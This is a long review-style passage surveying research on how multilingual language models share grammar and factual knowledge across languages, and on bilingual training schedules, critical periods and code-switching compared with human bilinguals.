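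Boguraev and colleagues found less transfer between languages with less similar grammars, which they measured by comparing lists of the languages' syntactic properties. This relationship was significant at all nine sentence positions they analysed. Language family predicted transfer less consistently, since languages often grouped with members of other families. Model size had no significant effect overall, although with only four models a modest effect would be hard to detect.

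In mGPT, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from other languages. These "hub" languages were structurally close to the others in the sample. Hub status correlated less strongly with the amount of training text, although the correlation was still 0.72 for pronoun gender. Each of these correlations is based on only 7 to 13 languages.

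Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, had already found shared grammatical features by a different method. They broke the middle-layer states of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B into features, as Anthropic did with Claude, and trained classifiers to recognise properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each property and language, they took the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. Up to half of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

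Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. Llama 3's training text was mostly English, so sharing did not require a balanced mixture of languages. The same was true of the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained.

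A classifier, like the logit lens, may detect information that the model does not use. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation without affecting the other properties. But some changes failed, and others produced nonsense, partly because the researchers usually had to raise the features far above their normal values.

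The two studies have different weaknesses. Boguraev and colleagues cite evidence that methods like Brinkmann's can find apparently meaningful features even in untrained models, and that the features change from one training run to the next. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their feature-finding network mostly on English text. It reconstructed other languages well, but it might have missed features specific to them, which would make grammar seem more shared than it is. Boguraev and colleagues avoid that problem by searching for a direction in each language separately, but their sentences are built from templates and are much more uniform than ordinary text.

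### Words, translations, meaning and word order

Each of these results could have a cause other than shared grammar, the simplest being repeated words. The PolyLM models showed priming from one Greek sentence to another, although they were not meant to handle Greek. Every Greek passive in the test contained the word *apó* ("by"), and a model can learn to predict a repeated word without having learned its meaning. The same models showed no priming from Greek to English, where no word was repeated. But Boguraev and colleagues found transfer above the control level between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens cannot explain all of the transfer.

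Translation equivalents are harder to rule out. The two Dutch primes about the cook and the boxer contain the same nouns and verb, so those words cannot favour either English target. But only the prepositional prime contains *aan*, which corresponds to "to" in the prepositional target. The same is true of Spanish *por* and English "by", and of Dutch *van* and English "of". Since models represent translations similarly in their middle layers, *aan* could make "to" more likely without any shared sentence structure. None of the cross-language priming experiments on models removes this cue.

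Boguraev and colleagues address a version of the problem by testing the directions on new answers. A direction trained on "is" and "are" should also work for "has" and "have" if it represents number rather than particular words. For number agreement it did, both within and across languages. For the embedded questions, the results were better than with random answers, but mostly not significantly. The test was impossible for pronouns because "he" and "she" had no suitable alternatives. Boguraev and colleagues also argue that translation alone would not produce stronger transfer between similar languages. That argument is less convincing, because in their data languages with similar grammars also share more cognates and tokens, which could make translations easier to align.

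Another problem is that the number and gender tests may measure meaning rather than grammar. "The men" is grammatically plural, but it also refers to more than one person, and "Mary" is a woman's name in any language. A shared concept of plurality or of being female could therefore produce the transfer. A better test would use words whose grammar and meaning differ, such as "trousers", which takes a plural verb in English, while French *pantalon* takes a singular one. The embedded questions depend much more on structure, but the control with new answers was weakest for them, and they covered only seven languages.

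Word order is another candidate, but the human evidence is mixed. In 2003, Loebell and Bock found priming between German and English for sentences about giving, which have the same word order in both languages, but not for passives, where German puts the verb last. In *Shared Syntactic Representations in Bilinguals*, Bernolet, Hartsuiker and Pickering similarly found priming for relative clauses between Dutch and German but not between Dutch and English. Yet other studies found priming between Korean and English, even though their verbs come in different places.

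Garcia and colleagues partly separated the effects of grammatical roles and word order by using Tagalog sentences to prime English passives. Tagalog puts the verb first, and can mention the person or thing acted on before the one acting without making it the subject. Priming was stronger when the person or thing acted on was also the subject, as in an English passive. It was strongest from Indonesian, which also shares English word order. Both grammatical roles and word order therefore seem to contribute to priming in people. However, Indonesian passives can also contain *oleh* ("by"), so having an equivalent word may account for some of the apparent effect of word order.

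The priming tests on models do not separate these influences, because most of their sentence pairs have the same word order in both languages. Word order is less likely to explain transfer in agreement, since changing "is" to "are" does not change the word order.

Even priming that depends on structure could come from two separate but linked representations. Michaelov and colleagues point out that similar structures tend to follow each other in text, and that a little code-switching in the training data could teach a model the same association across languages. Such a link would let a Spanish passive make an English one more likely, but it would not as easily explain why a direction found in English controls agreement in an entirely Italian sentence with no English before it. For number agreement, at least, the models seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms in both languages, even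 if what they share is partly the idea of "more than one".

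## Whether knowledge learned in one language can be used in another

Models often fail to share facts across languages, even though they partly share meaning and grammar. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. The model gave the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but often gave a wrong one when asked in Hebrew.

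The cross-lingual gap is a model's accuracy on questions asked in the language the facts come from, minus its accuracy on the same questions asked in another language. In an invented example, a model that correctly answers 60 of 100 questions from Hindi articles when asked in Hindi, and 45 when asked in Hebrew, has a gap of 15 percentage points.

A common test is ECLeKTic, which takes its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. Its transfer score counts a question only if the model answers correctly in both the article's language and the language the question is translated into. GPT-5 scored 50.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.3% and DeepSeek-R1 23.7%. A low score can also mean that the model doesn't know the fact in any language. A fact missing from Hebrew Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere in Hebrew, so researchers have to control the training text to measure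 transfer.

### Removing the subject of a fact from the Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a model trained on English and trained it further on about 55 billion tokens of Persian. Before the Persian training, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 facts. One fact was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The model could have learned this from English, but its Persian training data didn't mention Einstein.

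To test each fact, they completed a Persian sentence with the correct answer and with four plausible wrong ones, such as other cities if the answer was a city. They then checked which version the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Persian.

| Training text | All facts | Facts answered correctly in English | Facts answered wrongly in English |
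|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| English, then Persian without sentences containing both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |

Of the 258 facts the model got right in English, it also got 103 (39.9%) right in Persian without having read about their subjects in Persian. Guessing among five answers would give 20%, but the English-only model reached 26% in Persian, which is a more realistic baseline. At that rate the model would have got about 67 right, so only around 36 correct answers are evidence of transfer. Some of the 258 English answers must have been lucky guesses, so the true rate of transfer is probably somewhat higher than this suggests.

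When Oji and colleagues deleted a similar amount of Persian at random but kept every sentence about the 500 facts, the score was 61.6%, so the drop from 59.7% did not come from having less text.

Transfer depended heavily on how often English text mentioned the subject. It was minimal for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 51% for those with one to ten million, compared with 82% for the model trained on all the Persian text. English text rarely mentions Persian subjects, and only 25% of the facts about them transferred. That figure is based on just 24 facts the model had answered correctly in English, of which six transferred.

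This test is demanding because the model has to identify Einstein from an unfamiliar spelling. Oji and colleagues also tried putting the names back in neutral Persian sentences, and the transfer score fell further, to 35.6%. Familiarity with a name is evidently not enough for transfer, though the neutral sentences did not help the model connect the Persian name to the English one.

### Invented facts and two copies of English

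Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models on two languages from scratch and mixed in documents stating each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. Afterwards they tested the models with multiple-choice questions and estimated how much each exposure had contributed:

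accuracy in A = constant + a × exposures in A + b × exposures in B

value of an exposure in B = 100 × b ÷ a

A value of 100% means that training on a fact in B improves the model's answers in A as much as training on it in A. At 1%, 100 documents in B help as much as one in A. The values are approximate because the formula assumes that every exposure raises accuracy by the same amount, while accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off. They can also fall slightly below zero by chance.

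| Languages and treatment | Value of an exposure in the other language (%) |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9 |
| English and Russian | 1.9 |
| Two copies of English | −2.6 |
| Two copies of English, 7 billion parameters | −1.5 |
| Two copies of English, 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6 |
| Two copies of English, 50% of each embedding shared | 82.7 |
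| Two copies of English, same starting embeddings | 78.6 |

Gaber and colleagues gave every token a duplicate, so that the same English sentence could be written in either of two vocabularies with no tokens in common. The two copies of English had identical grammar, meaning and culture, yet the model could not use facts learned in one copy when working in the other. It had learned similarly structured embeddings for both copies, but not which tokens corresponded to each other.

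In the earlier work with BERT, replacing the English characters with unrelated symbols hardly reduced transfer. That seems to contradict this result, but those experiments measured how well a model carried a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, from one language to another. Gaber and colleagues conclude that a model can align the general structure of two languages without sharing the facts it learns in each.

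Separate vocabularies explain only part of the poor transfer between natural languages. Gaber and colleagues replaced each word of the Arabic text with an English translation, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the value of an exposure from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same change raised it to 23.3% for Russian. Most of the benefit of reading a fact in the question's own language was still missing. The translations had to be meaningful, since a shuffled dictionary gave only 3.0%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%.

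### Separate storage, different scripts and unmatched names

These results suggest that models store the same fact separately for each language. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing facts in the parameters of Llama 3.1. If the model stored each fact once for all languages, an edit made in English should change the answer in every language. On one of their two test sets, the editing method that worked best in English made the new answer more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

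The evidence for separate storage is indirect. Verma and colleagues point out that an editing method may write a fact somewhere other than where the model originally stored it. The model could also store a fact once but reach it by different routes for questions in Hindi and English. Editing the English route would then leave the Hindi answer unchanged.

The pattern also resembles a difference between scripts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) examined this difference in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, using five models that write out their reasoning before answering. They predicted whether each answer on ECLeKTic and a similar test, MultiLoKo, would be correct from several factors, including the model's reading comprehension in the language of the question. A shared script between the question and the fact's original language raised the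 probability of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once they accounted for script, neither belonging to the same language family nor even being the same language made a significant difference.

Bandarkar and colleagues describe this as 13% lower accuracy across scripts, but the figures are percentage points. A 13-point drop is large for models that answered only about a quarter of the ECLeKTic questions correctly. The unadjusted difference was smaller, between 6 and 7 points in the three models for which they list it, so the estimated size of the barrier depends partly on the other factors the calculation adjusts for.

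The difficulty may lie in names. Bandarkar and colleagues began the models' reasoning with the key name from the question in its original language and script. This improved accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts, compared with 0.5 points on the rest. In Qwen3-235B, it closed more than a third of the gap between the two groups. Piratla and colleagues found a larger effect in Gemini 2.0 models, where leaving the original names in the translated questions recovered 60–70% of the lost accuracy. However, a name in Hindi script also indicates which language the fact probably comes from, and that hint could itself help.

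Models can recognise a name in a given script even when it didn't appear in that script in their training data. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini in different languages which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a place that web pages mention only in Hindi, English and Korean. Gemini answered correctly in almost every language.

### Correct on average, but less consistent

The Hebrew answers about Kreeda Bharti suggest another explanation, which is that the model favoured the right answer in both languages but was less confident in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues argue that if the model had no access to the fact in Hebrew, its guesses should range over many centuries. Instead they clustered around 1992.

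Suppose that in Hindi a model gives the correct year a probability of 80% and two wrong years 10% each. If the scores behind these probabilities are halved for Hebrew, the softmax function gives about 59% to the correct year and 21% to each wrong one. The model will make many more mistakes in Hebrew, but the correct year is still its most likely answer, so asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer should remove most of the gap between the languages. If a wrong year were the most likely answer in Hebrew, this method would tend to select that wrong year.

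Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question in each language and compared the averages. The results in different languages became more similar as they combined more answers. They estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, and 95% of the questions in a mixed-language multiple-choice test, fit the explanation of greater variance. Answers also matched across languages more often on questions that the model answered consistently in the original language.

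The 90% figure probably overstates how well this explanation fits. It counts questions whose average answers in two languages are hard to tell apart, which could also happen if the model is guessing in both. A model that knows nothing about a modern Indian organisation might still reasonably guess a founding year near 1992.

Greater variance is also compatible with the other explanations, because it describes the errors but not their cause. A model that only partly recognises a name in Hebrew script might well give scattered answers centred on the right one. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the variance increases. Their results do make complete separation unlikely in large models, but those models may have been trained on the same fact in several languages, a possibility that using invented facts rules out.

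### What narrows the gap

Piratla and colleagues found that adding translations of the question in five more languages improved the ECLeKTic transfer scores of all five models they tested. GPT-5's score rose from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23.7% to 35.7%. None of the added translations used the script of the original article, so they could not simply reveal the original name. The translations came with the test, but an ordinary user would have to produce them.

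Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models reason in a different language from the question and then translate their answer back. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in the question's language improved transfer by 6 points and reasoning in English improved it by 9. The gain was 15 points when the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then chose a language, which took about as much computation as reasoning in the question's language. Combining answers from several languages took the most computation and improved transfer by up to 21 points.

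Changing language also helped with facts that have a Wikipedia article in every language tested. The model that chose its own language gained 16 points on these facts, compared with 7 from reasoning in the question's language. Some failures therefore involved facts that were available in the question's language but that the model had trouble retrieving.

Further training has had smaller effects so far. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a foreign name might originally have been spelled. One of them, Qwen3-30B, improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic. All these methods can only help a model retrieve what it has already stored. The word-by-word translation of Arabic is applied earlier, while the model is learning, but it increases the number of tokens in the Arabic text by about 30%.

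### Playing games and reading passages

A model might fail at a task in Hebrew because it cannot retrieve a fact, reasons less well in Hebrew, or misunderstands what it reads. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate reasoning by having three small models play games against themselves, with the same rules and board but with each side receiving its instructions in a different language. The models played 518,400 games across eight languages. A model equally skilled in all eight should have won about as often in each.

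English was the strongest language on average in all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. The gaps between languages were largest in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, and smallest in a simplified form of poker. Script cannot explain all of these gaps, because the Gemma model's worst language in noughts and crosses was German, which uses the same alphabet as English. Its wins minus losses averaged −0.22 per game in German. When the instructions stayed in German but the model reasoned in English, its score rose to +0.20, close to the +0.25 it achieved entirely in English. This suggests that the model understood the German instructions well enough and that most of its weakness came from reasoning in German.

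In poker, changing the reasoning language made up at most half of the difference. The games can also still depend on knowledge. Nim, in which players take objects from piles, has a known winning strategy, which two of the models mentioned far less often in Arabic and Hebrew. An invalid move could lose a game, so the scores also partly reflect how well a model followed the required format.

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, supplied the facts in a passage and changed only its language. The questions and the answers were always in English. Five models scored 0.456 on a measure of how many words their answers shared with a reference answer, which runs from 0 to 1, when the passage was in English. Across 16 other languages, the score was 0.078 lower, a loss of about 17%.

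This probably overstates the difference in understanding. A model that reads an English passage can reuse its wording, which is likely to match the English reference answer, whereas a model that reads Swahili has to generate its own wording. Even Portuguese, which has plenty of training text, scored 0.061 below English. But when people compared pairs of answers and had a preference, they chose the answer based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time, so the scoring doesn't explain all of the difference.

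The gap was larger for languages with less digital text, but da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive effect of script. This fits the idea that script matters mainly when a model has to retrieve a fact from memory, since here the passage contains both the name and the answer. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three models in 12 languages and found that they did better in several Romance languages than in English, although they did worse than people in every language.

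### Language-dependent memory in people

Bilingual people also find some things easier to remember in one language than in the other. Marian and Neisser (2000), in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, asked Russian-English bilinguals to describe events from their lives in response to single words. Participants were more likely to recall events from times when they had been speaking the language of the interview. In a second experiment, the language of the interview and the language of the prompt word each affected which events they recalled.

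A similar effect occurs with learned facts, according to the review *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, 2025). In a 2007 study, Mandarin-English bilinguals answered general-knowledge questions faster and more accurately in the language in which they had learned the answer. The effect was more likely when a question had several correct answers than when it had only one, as with the capital of Illinois. For example, when asked to name a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance, participants could answer with the Statue of Liberty or a statue of Mao.

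A 2006 study by Marian and Fausey is closer to the experiments on models because it controlled what people learned. They taught English-Spanish bilinguals material on biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one language, then tested them in the same language or the other. Only participants who were about equally proficient in both languages gave more correct answers when the languages matched. For people with one weaker language, the difficulty of using it seems to outweigh any benefit of a match.

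The usual explanation is that a memory includes some of the circumstances in which it formed, and that recreating them helps to bring it back. Divers who learned words underwater, for example, remembered them better underwater. Language can be one of these circumstances. On this explanation, a bilingual person still has the memory when using the other language, but that language is a poorer cue for it. Diskind and colleagues' results look similar, since changing the language retrieved facts that the model already had.

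The small models resemble people less on the invented facts. *Two Measures of Bilingualism in the Memories of Immigrants and Indigenous Minorities* covered five groups of bilinguals and found that up to 48% of memories were recalled in a language other than that of the session or the prompt. The models, by contrast, gained almost nothing in English from a fact they had read in Arabic. They also failed on questions with one correct answer, where the effect in people is weakest.

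Gaber and colleagues contrast their models with human multilinguals but did not test any people. The human results cannot be converted into their measure, because a difference in recall between matching and non-matching languages does not show how much each exposure contributed. To compare models and people directly, researchers could teach balanced bilinguals invented facts a varying number of times in each language and calculate the same ratio.

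## How the order and mix of exposure affects a bilingual model

Researchers can teach adults invented facts in two languages, but they cannot randomly assign children to grow up with one language or two. Studies of bilingual children therefore have to compare families that already differ in how much they talk, what they talk about and who speaks which language. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) avoided this problem by using small language models, whose training they could control. Changing only one factor is still hard, because a model that starts English later usually gets less English as well.

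### Five schedules for learning English

Salhan and colleagues trained the Beetle models on five schedules, always with English as the second language.

| Schedule | When English appears | English share of all training text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Evenly throughout | 50 |
| Halfway, to an even mixture | From the midpoint, rising to half the text | 25 |
| Halfway, to mostly English | From the midpoint, rising to two thirds of the text | 33.5 |
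| Bursts | Throughout, in irregular episodes | 20 |
| Late | After 80% of training, rising to half the text | 10 |

They tested how well each model's surprisal predicted the reading times of people who read English as a second language. The data came from MECO, a collection of eye-movement records from many countries, and reading time was measured as gaze duration, the time a reader spends on a word before first looking away. Across readers with seven different first languages, models that were introduced to English partway through training generally predicted reading times better than those trained on the balanced schedule. The benefit was largest for Russian, German and Dutch readers and smaller for Chinese readers. The small models also mostly predicted reading times at least as well as larger multilingual models.

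Salhan and colleagues say that neither overall proficiency nor the balance of languages explains the effect. But the models with a later start had also received less English, so the apparent match between the model's history and the reader's may reflect the amount of English instead. The models with the most training, on 24 billion tokens, fitted the Dutch, German and Chinese readers best, which also counts against the match in histories.

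The schedules ranked differently on grammar. On BLiMP, the English grammar test on which guessing scores 50%, the balanced models trained on 100 million tokens averaged 61.6% across 15 first languages. The next best schedule, with English in bursts, averaged 56.3%. The paper describes the overall mixture of languages as fixed, but the balanced models received five times as much English as the late ones, and this extra English is the simplest explanation for their better grammar. Having some English from the beginning may also help, since the burst schedule beat two others that contained more English. But each model was trained only once, so that result could be chance.

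Every bilingual schedule beat the control models, which averaged 52.9%. But the controls had trained only on the first language, Dutch or Turkish, so the comparison shows only that training on English improves English, not that knowing the first language helped a model to learn it. Measuring transfer requires a control trained on the same amount of English and nothing else. Zeng and colleagues made that comparison, with 50 million words of English for each model, and found that adding a second language made no measurable difference to performance on English grammar.

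When English first appeared, the models suddenly became worse at predicting sentences in their first language, and then partly recovered. The decline was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German. By the end, the models' grammar in their first languages was only slightly worse, with the best bilingual schedule scoring 85.1% on a grammar test, compared with 86.0% for the controls.

Structural priming gives better evidence of a connection between the languages. Salhan and colleagues tested whether Dutch possessives made the matching English ones more probable. Their models were trained on either 24 billion tokens of web text or 100 million tokens of text suited to children. The effect was significant for nine of the ten combinations of schedule and training text, and just missed significance in the tenth (p = 0.051). It appeared even in the late models, for which English was only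 a tenth of the training text. The timing of English therefore seems to affect how well the model learns English or predicts reading times more than it affects whether the two grammars become connected.

### A model for each reader's first language

If a Dutch-English model predicts how Dutch people read English, the Dutch training may be responsible, or a Turkish-English model might do just as well. Beetle's reading test could not distinguish these cases because it had no English-only model and did not test models on readers whose first language differed from the model's. Issam, Winther and Frank (2026) added both controls in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*.

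They trained GPT-2 models on English and one of eleven other languages. English started at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and the first language continued alongside it. For each pair they also trained an English-only model with the same tokenizer, which made 55 models in total. Like Salhan and colleagues, they used MECO, but they examined four measures of reading time:

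- **First fixation** is the length of the first look at a word.
- **Gaze duration** adds any further looks before the eyes leave the word.
- **Go-past time** runs from the first look until the eyes move beyond the word, including time spent rereading earlier text.
- **Total fixation** adds up all the looks at the word, including later returns to it.

On the last three measures, surprisal from the bilingual models predicted second-language reading better than surprisal from the English-only models did. The bilingual models had almost no advantage for native English readers, so they were not better at predicting reading in general.

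Issam and colleagues next compared matched models, whose first language was the reader's own, with mismatched ones. For a German reader, the German-English model is matched and the other ten are mismatched. They put the surprisal from one model of each kind into the same statistical analysis and checked whether each improved the prediction beyond what the other explained. The table shows how often the improvement was significant.

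| Reading measure | Matched model adds information (%) | Mismatched model adds information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 17.0 | 23.2 |
| Gaze duration | 55.0 | 30.4 |
| Go-past time | 53.7 | 30.8 |
| Total fixation | 77.3 | 64.3 |

The matched models added information more often than the mismatched ones on every measure except first fixations. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's first language can affect its English in a way that resembles the effect on people. But for total fixation, the mismatched models also helped in nearly two thirds of the comparisons, perhaps because two imperfect estimates of a word's surprisal predict better together than either does alone, whatever the languages. The gap between matched and mismatched models, which isolates the effect of the first language, is wider for gaze duration and go-past time than for total fixation. Issam and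 colleagues trained each model only once, and the improvements are very small (they are plotted in ten-thousandths).

For readers whose first language uses the Latin alphabet, the matched models already had an advantage in gaze duration, but for the others it appeared only in go-past time and total fixation. Issam and colleagues suggest that BIA+ could explain this difference. English letters can directly activate Dutch words but not Chinese ones, so Chinese can influence the reader only later, through sound or meaning. They do not consider this explanation established, and the cause might equally lie in the models, since Chinese and English share few tokens.

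The advantage of bilingual over English-only surprisal also depended on readers' proficiency. In go-past time and total fixation, it was greatest for readers who scored between 65% and 80% on an English vocabulary test, and fell towards zero above 90%. Issam and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that beginners depend mainly on simple properties such as word frequency, while very advanced readers behave much like native speakers. Readers in between use context to form expectations, but their first language still influences those expectations.

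Starting English later had no consistent effect across the four measures. Go-past time was the only measure where the advantages over the English-only and mismatched models both tended to grow with a later start. As in Beetle, a later start also meant less exposure to English.

### Is there a critical period?

Adults learn a second language faster than children at first, but children more often reach a native-like level, according to the *Study protocol* of a brain-imaging project. Many researchers attribute this to a critical period, a stage of life after which learning a language becomes harder, but they disagree about when it ends. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites a study that put the end at three and a half years, while the *Study protocol* cites a large study in which grammar learning declined strongly only from the age of 17. Even so, in *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition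 Defective?*, between 33% and 91% of adult learners scored within the range of native speakers, depending on the task.

Age also affects forgetting. Adults who emigrate rarely lose their first language completely, but children can. Some Korean children who had lived in Korea for up to eight years before French families adopted them could no longer recognise Korean as adults.

One explanation for both effects is that the brain becomes less adaptable as it matures. Another is that learning itself reduces adaptability, because a network that has learned one language well becomes hard to change. A language model does not mature, so if learning alone can cause these effects, a model should show them too.

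Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested this with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words. They used 600 million tokens of English and the same amount of German or Finnish. Unlike Salhan and colleagues, they gave the models equal amounts of English whether it came first, came second, or alternated with the other language from the start.

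The models differed from people on both counts. Models that started English after finishing German or Finnish learned English as well as models trained on both languages from the start, or slightly better. They also rapidly forgot the first language once training on it stopped. Increasing the training from 6 passes through each language's text to 48 did not prevent this, but continuing to train on the first language did.

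Constantinescu and colleagues then made the models less adaptable on purpose. During training on the second language, they added a penalty to the loss, the error that training reduces:

loss = prediction error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing the parameters

The penalty is larger for changes to parameters that mattered more to the first language, and λ sets its strength. When λ is zero, training is normal. When it is high, the model keeps its first language but learns hardly any of the second. The researchers chose a value at which the model ended up about equally good at both. It retained much of the first language and learned the second less well, as people who start a second language late tend to do.

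This experiment shows that one change can produce both effects, but it is weak evidence that the same thing happens in people, because the researchers built the loss of adaptability into the model and adjusted its strength. The results from the unmodified models are more informative because they contradict the strong claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period through experience. A brain might still do so for reasons that do not apply to these models. *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model* (Muller and colleagues, 2025) tested individual grammatical rules from earlier studies of people and also mostly found no human-like critical period.

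The similarity of the languages also mattered surprisingly little. When Constantinescu and colleagues tried a wider range of first languages, training on the programming language Java prepared a model for English grammar better than training on most natural languages did. Languages related to English gave a slight advantage in predicting English text, but they helped with grammar only when the penalty was on.

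### What remains of a lost language

Text models may be the wrong place to look for a critical period, since *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* names pronunciation alongside grammar as the areas where most researchers expect one. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained speech models on recordings of parents talking to young children and tested whether they could distinguish English sounds, such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog". The results were the opposite of the human pattern. Models that had spent longer on Japanese or French before starting English generally did as well as or better than those that started sooner, and models that had spent longer on English before switching to another language tended to lose more of their English.

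Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler traces in *Lost but not erased*. People adopted from Korea as children can learn Korean sounds faster than others, even when they remember none of the language. To imitate this history, the researchers trained speech-recognition models on some German, for example, and then only on French. The models soon recognised German no better than if they had received scrambled audio. Their accuracy in French reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

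In later training on German, the "adopted" models, which had switched from German to French, reached a set level of accuracy in 14% fewer steps than models that knew only French and 13% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German in particular. The trace of German was strongest in the first four of the twelve layers that process the sound, and replacing those layers with a French-only model's removed more of the advantage than replacing any others.

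Plantinga and colleagues conclude that early experience can leave lasting traces without any biological loss of adaptability. Their evidence is good for relearning. But the defining sign of a critical period in second-language learning is that late starters do worse, and these models learned French almost perfectly. The researchers also switched languages soon after the models had acquired basic skills, so the experiment did not simulate someone starting a second language as an adult.

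### Does mixing languages confuse a learner?

In all these experiments, each sentence was meant to be in one language. Issam and colleagues filtered out mixed sentences because earlier work had found that these increase transfer between languages. But according to *Leamos Juntos!*, studies in the United States and Canada suggest that code-switching is common among bilingual parents, though the amount varies widely. Parents were long advised to keep to one language each, for fear that mixing would confuse the child.

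Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds of input. They used commercial language models to write 100 million words of English conversation between parents and children and translate them into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch, so they could vary the language without changing the content. The bilingual models received half of the conversations in English and half in the other language. In one version, each speaker kept to one language. In another, either speaker could use different languages in different conversations. A third version switched languages between sentences, and a fourth switched within them.

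The bilingual models' scores on English grammar and word meaning were within the normal variation of models trained only on the same amount of English, and they also learned the other language. Separating the languages by speaker brought no clear benefit. The results were similar with transcripts of real conversations with children, which the researchers translated into Spanish. The English-only models scored 72.1% on English grammar, the bilingual models 73.3%, and those trained on text that switched between languages 73.6%, with a variation of about 1.5 points between training runs.

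Mixing did worsen one measure, perplexity on unswitched Chinese text, which rose from 6.0 for the bilingual models to 16.6 after training with switches within sentences and 23.9 after training with switches between sentences. Zeng and colleagues think switches between sentences are harder because the text contains fewer clues to when one is coming. These figures are hard to compare exactly because each version had its own tokenizer.

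The absence of confusion is weak evidence about how models handle a second language in particular. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled the order of the Spanish words, English scores did not change, so proper Spanish helped the models' English no more than shuffled Spanish did. Even random characters did little harm when the tokenizer was held constant. The models, including one with only 16 million parameters, evidently had enough capacity to learn English whatever else was in the training text.

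Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, found larger effects, both good and bad. They replaced about 10% of the words in about 100 million tokens of text, in English and either Dutch or Chinese, with translations from an automatically built dictionary. One test measured how often a model's representation of an English sentence was closer to its translation than to any of 999 other sentences.

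For Dutch, the success rate rose from 13.9% without switching to as much as 30.5% with it. For Chinese, it fell from 5.6% to less than 3%. Switching left the average scores on grammar and other basic language tests almost unchanged for English and Dutch, but lowered them by about 4 percentage points for Chinese. Huang and colleagues point out that their dictionary and word classification were unreliable, which may have hurt the Chinese results more, so the difference between the languages themselves is only one possible cause of the gap.

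Huang and colleagues also tried to make the switching more like that of bilingual people. Bilingual children switch less as they become more proficient, so one version reduced switching over the course of training. Another switched only nouns, verbs and adjectives. The researchers describe the effects of these choices as relatively small, which fits the grammar scores but not the translation test. The 30.5% on that test came from replacing words at random and at a constant rate, while the version with both refinements reached only 17.2%. The last quarter of that version's training contained no switching, which may have weakened the connection between the languages.

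Research on children mostly suggests that mixed exposure does not confuse them. Infants can distinguish languages by rhythm and sound within their first few months, and Zeng and colleagues conclude from earlier research that "one speaker, one language" is neither harmful nor necessary. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that bilingual children reach the main milestones at about the same age as other children. They also cite a 2023 study in which children needed fewer repetitions to learn new words when they heard speech that switched between languages. Language distance may matter for children too, since *Language Distance Moderates the Effect of a Mixed-Language Environment on New-Word Learning* reports an effect in four-year-olds.

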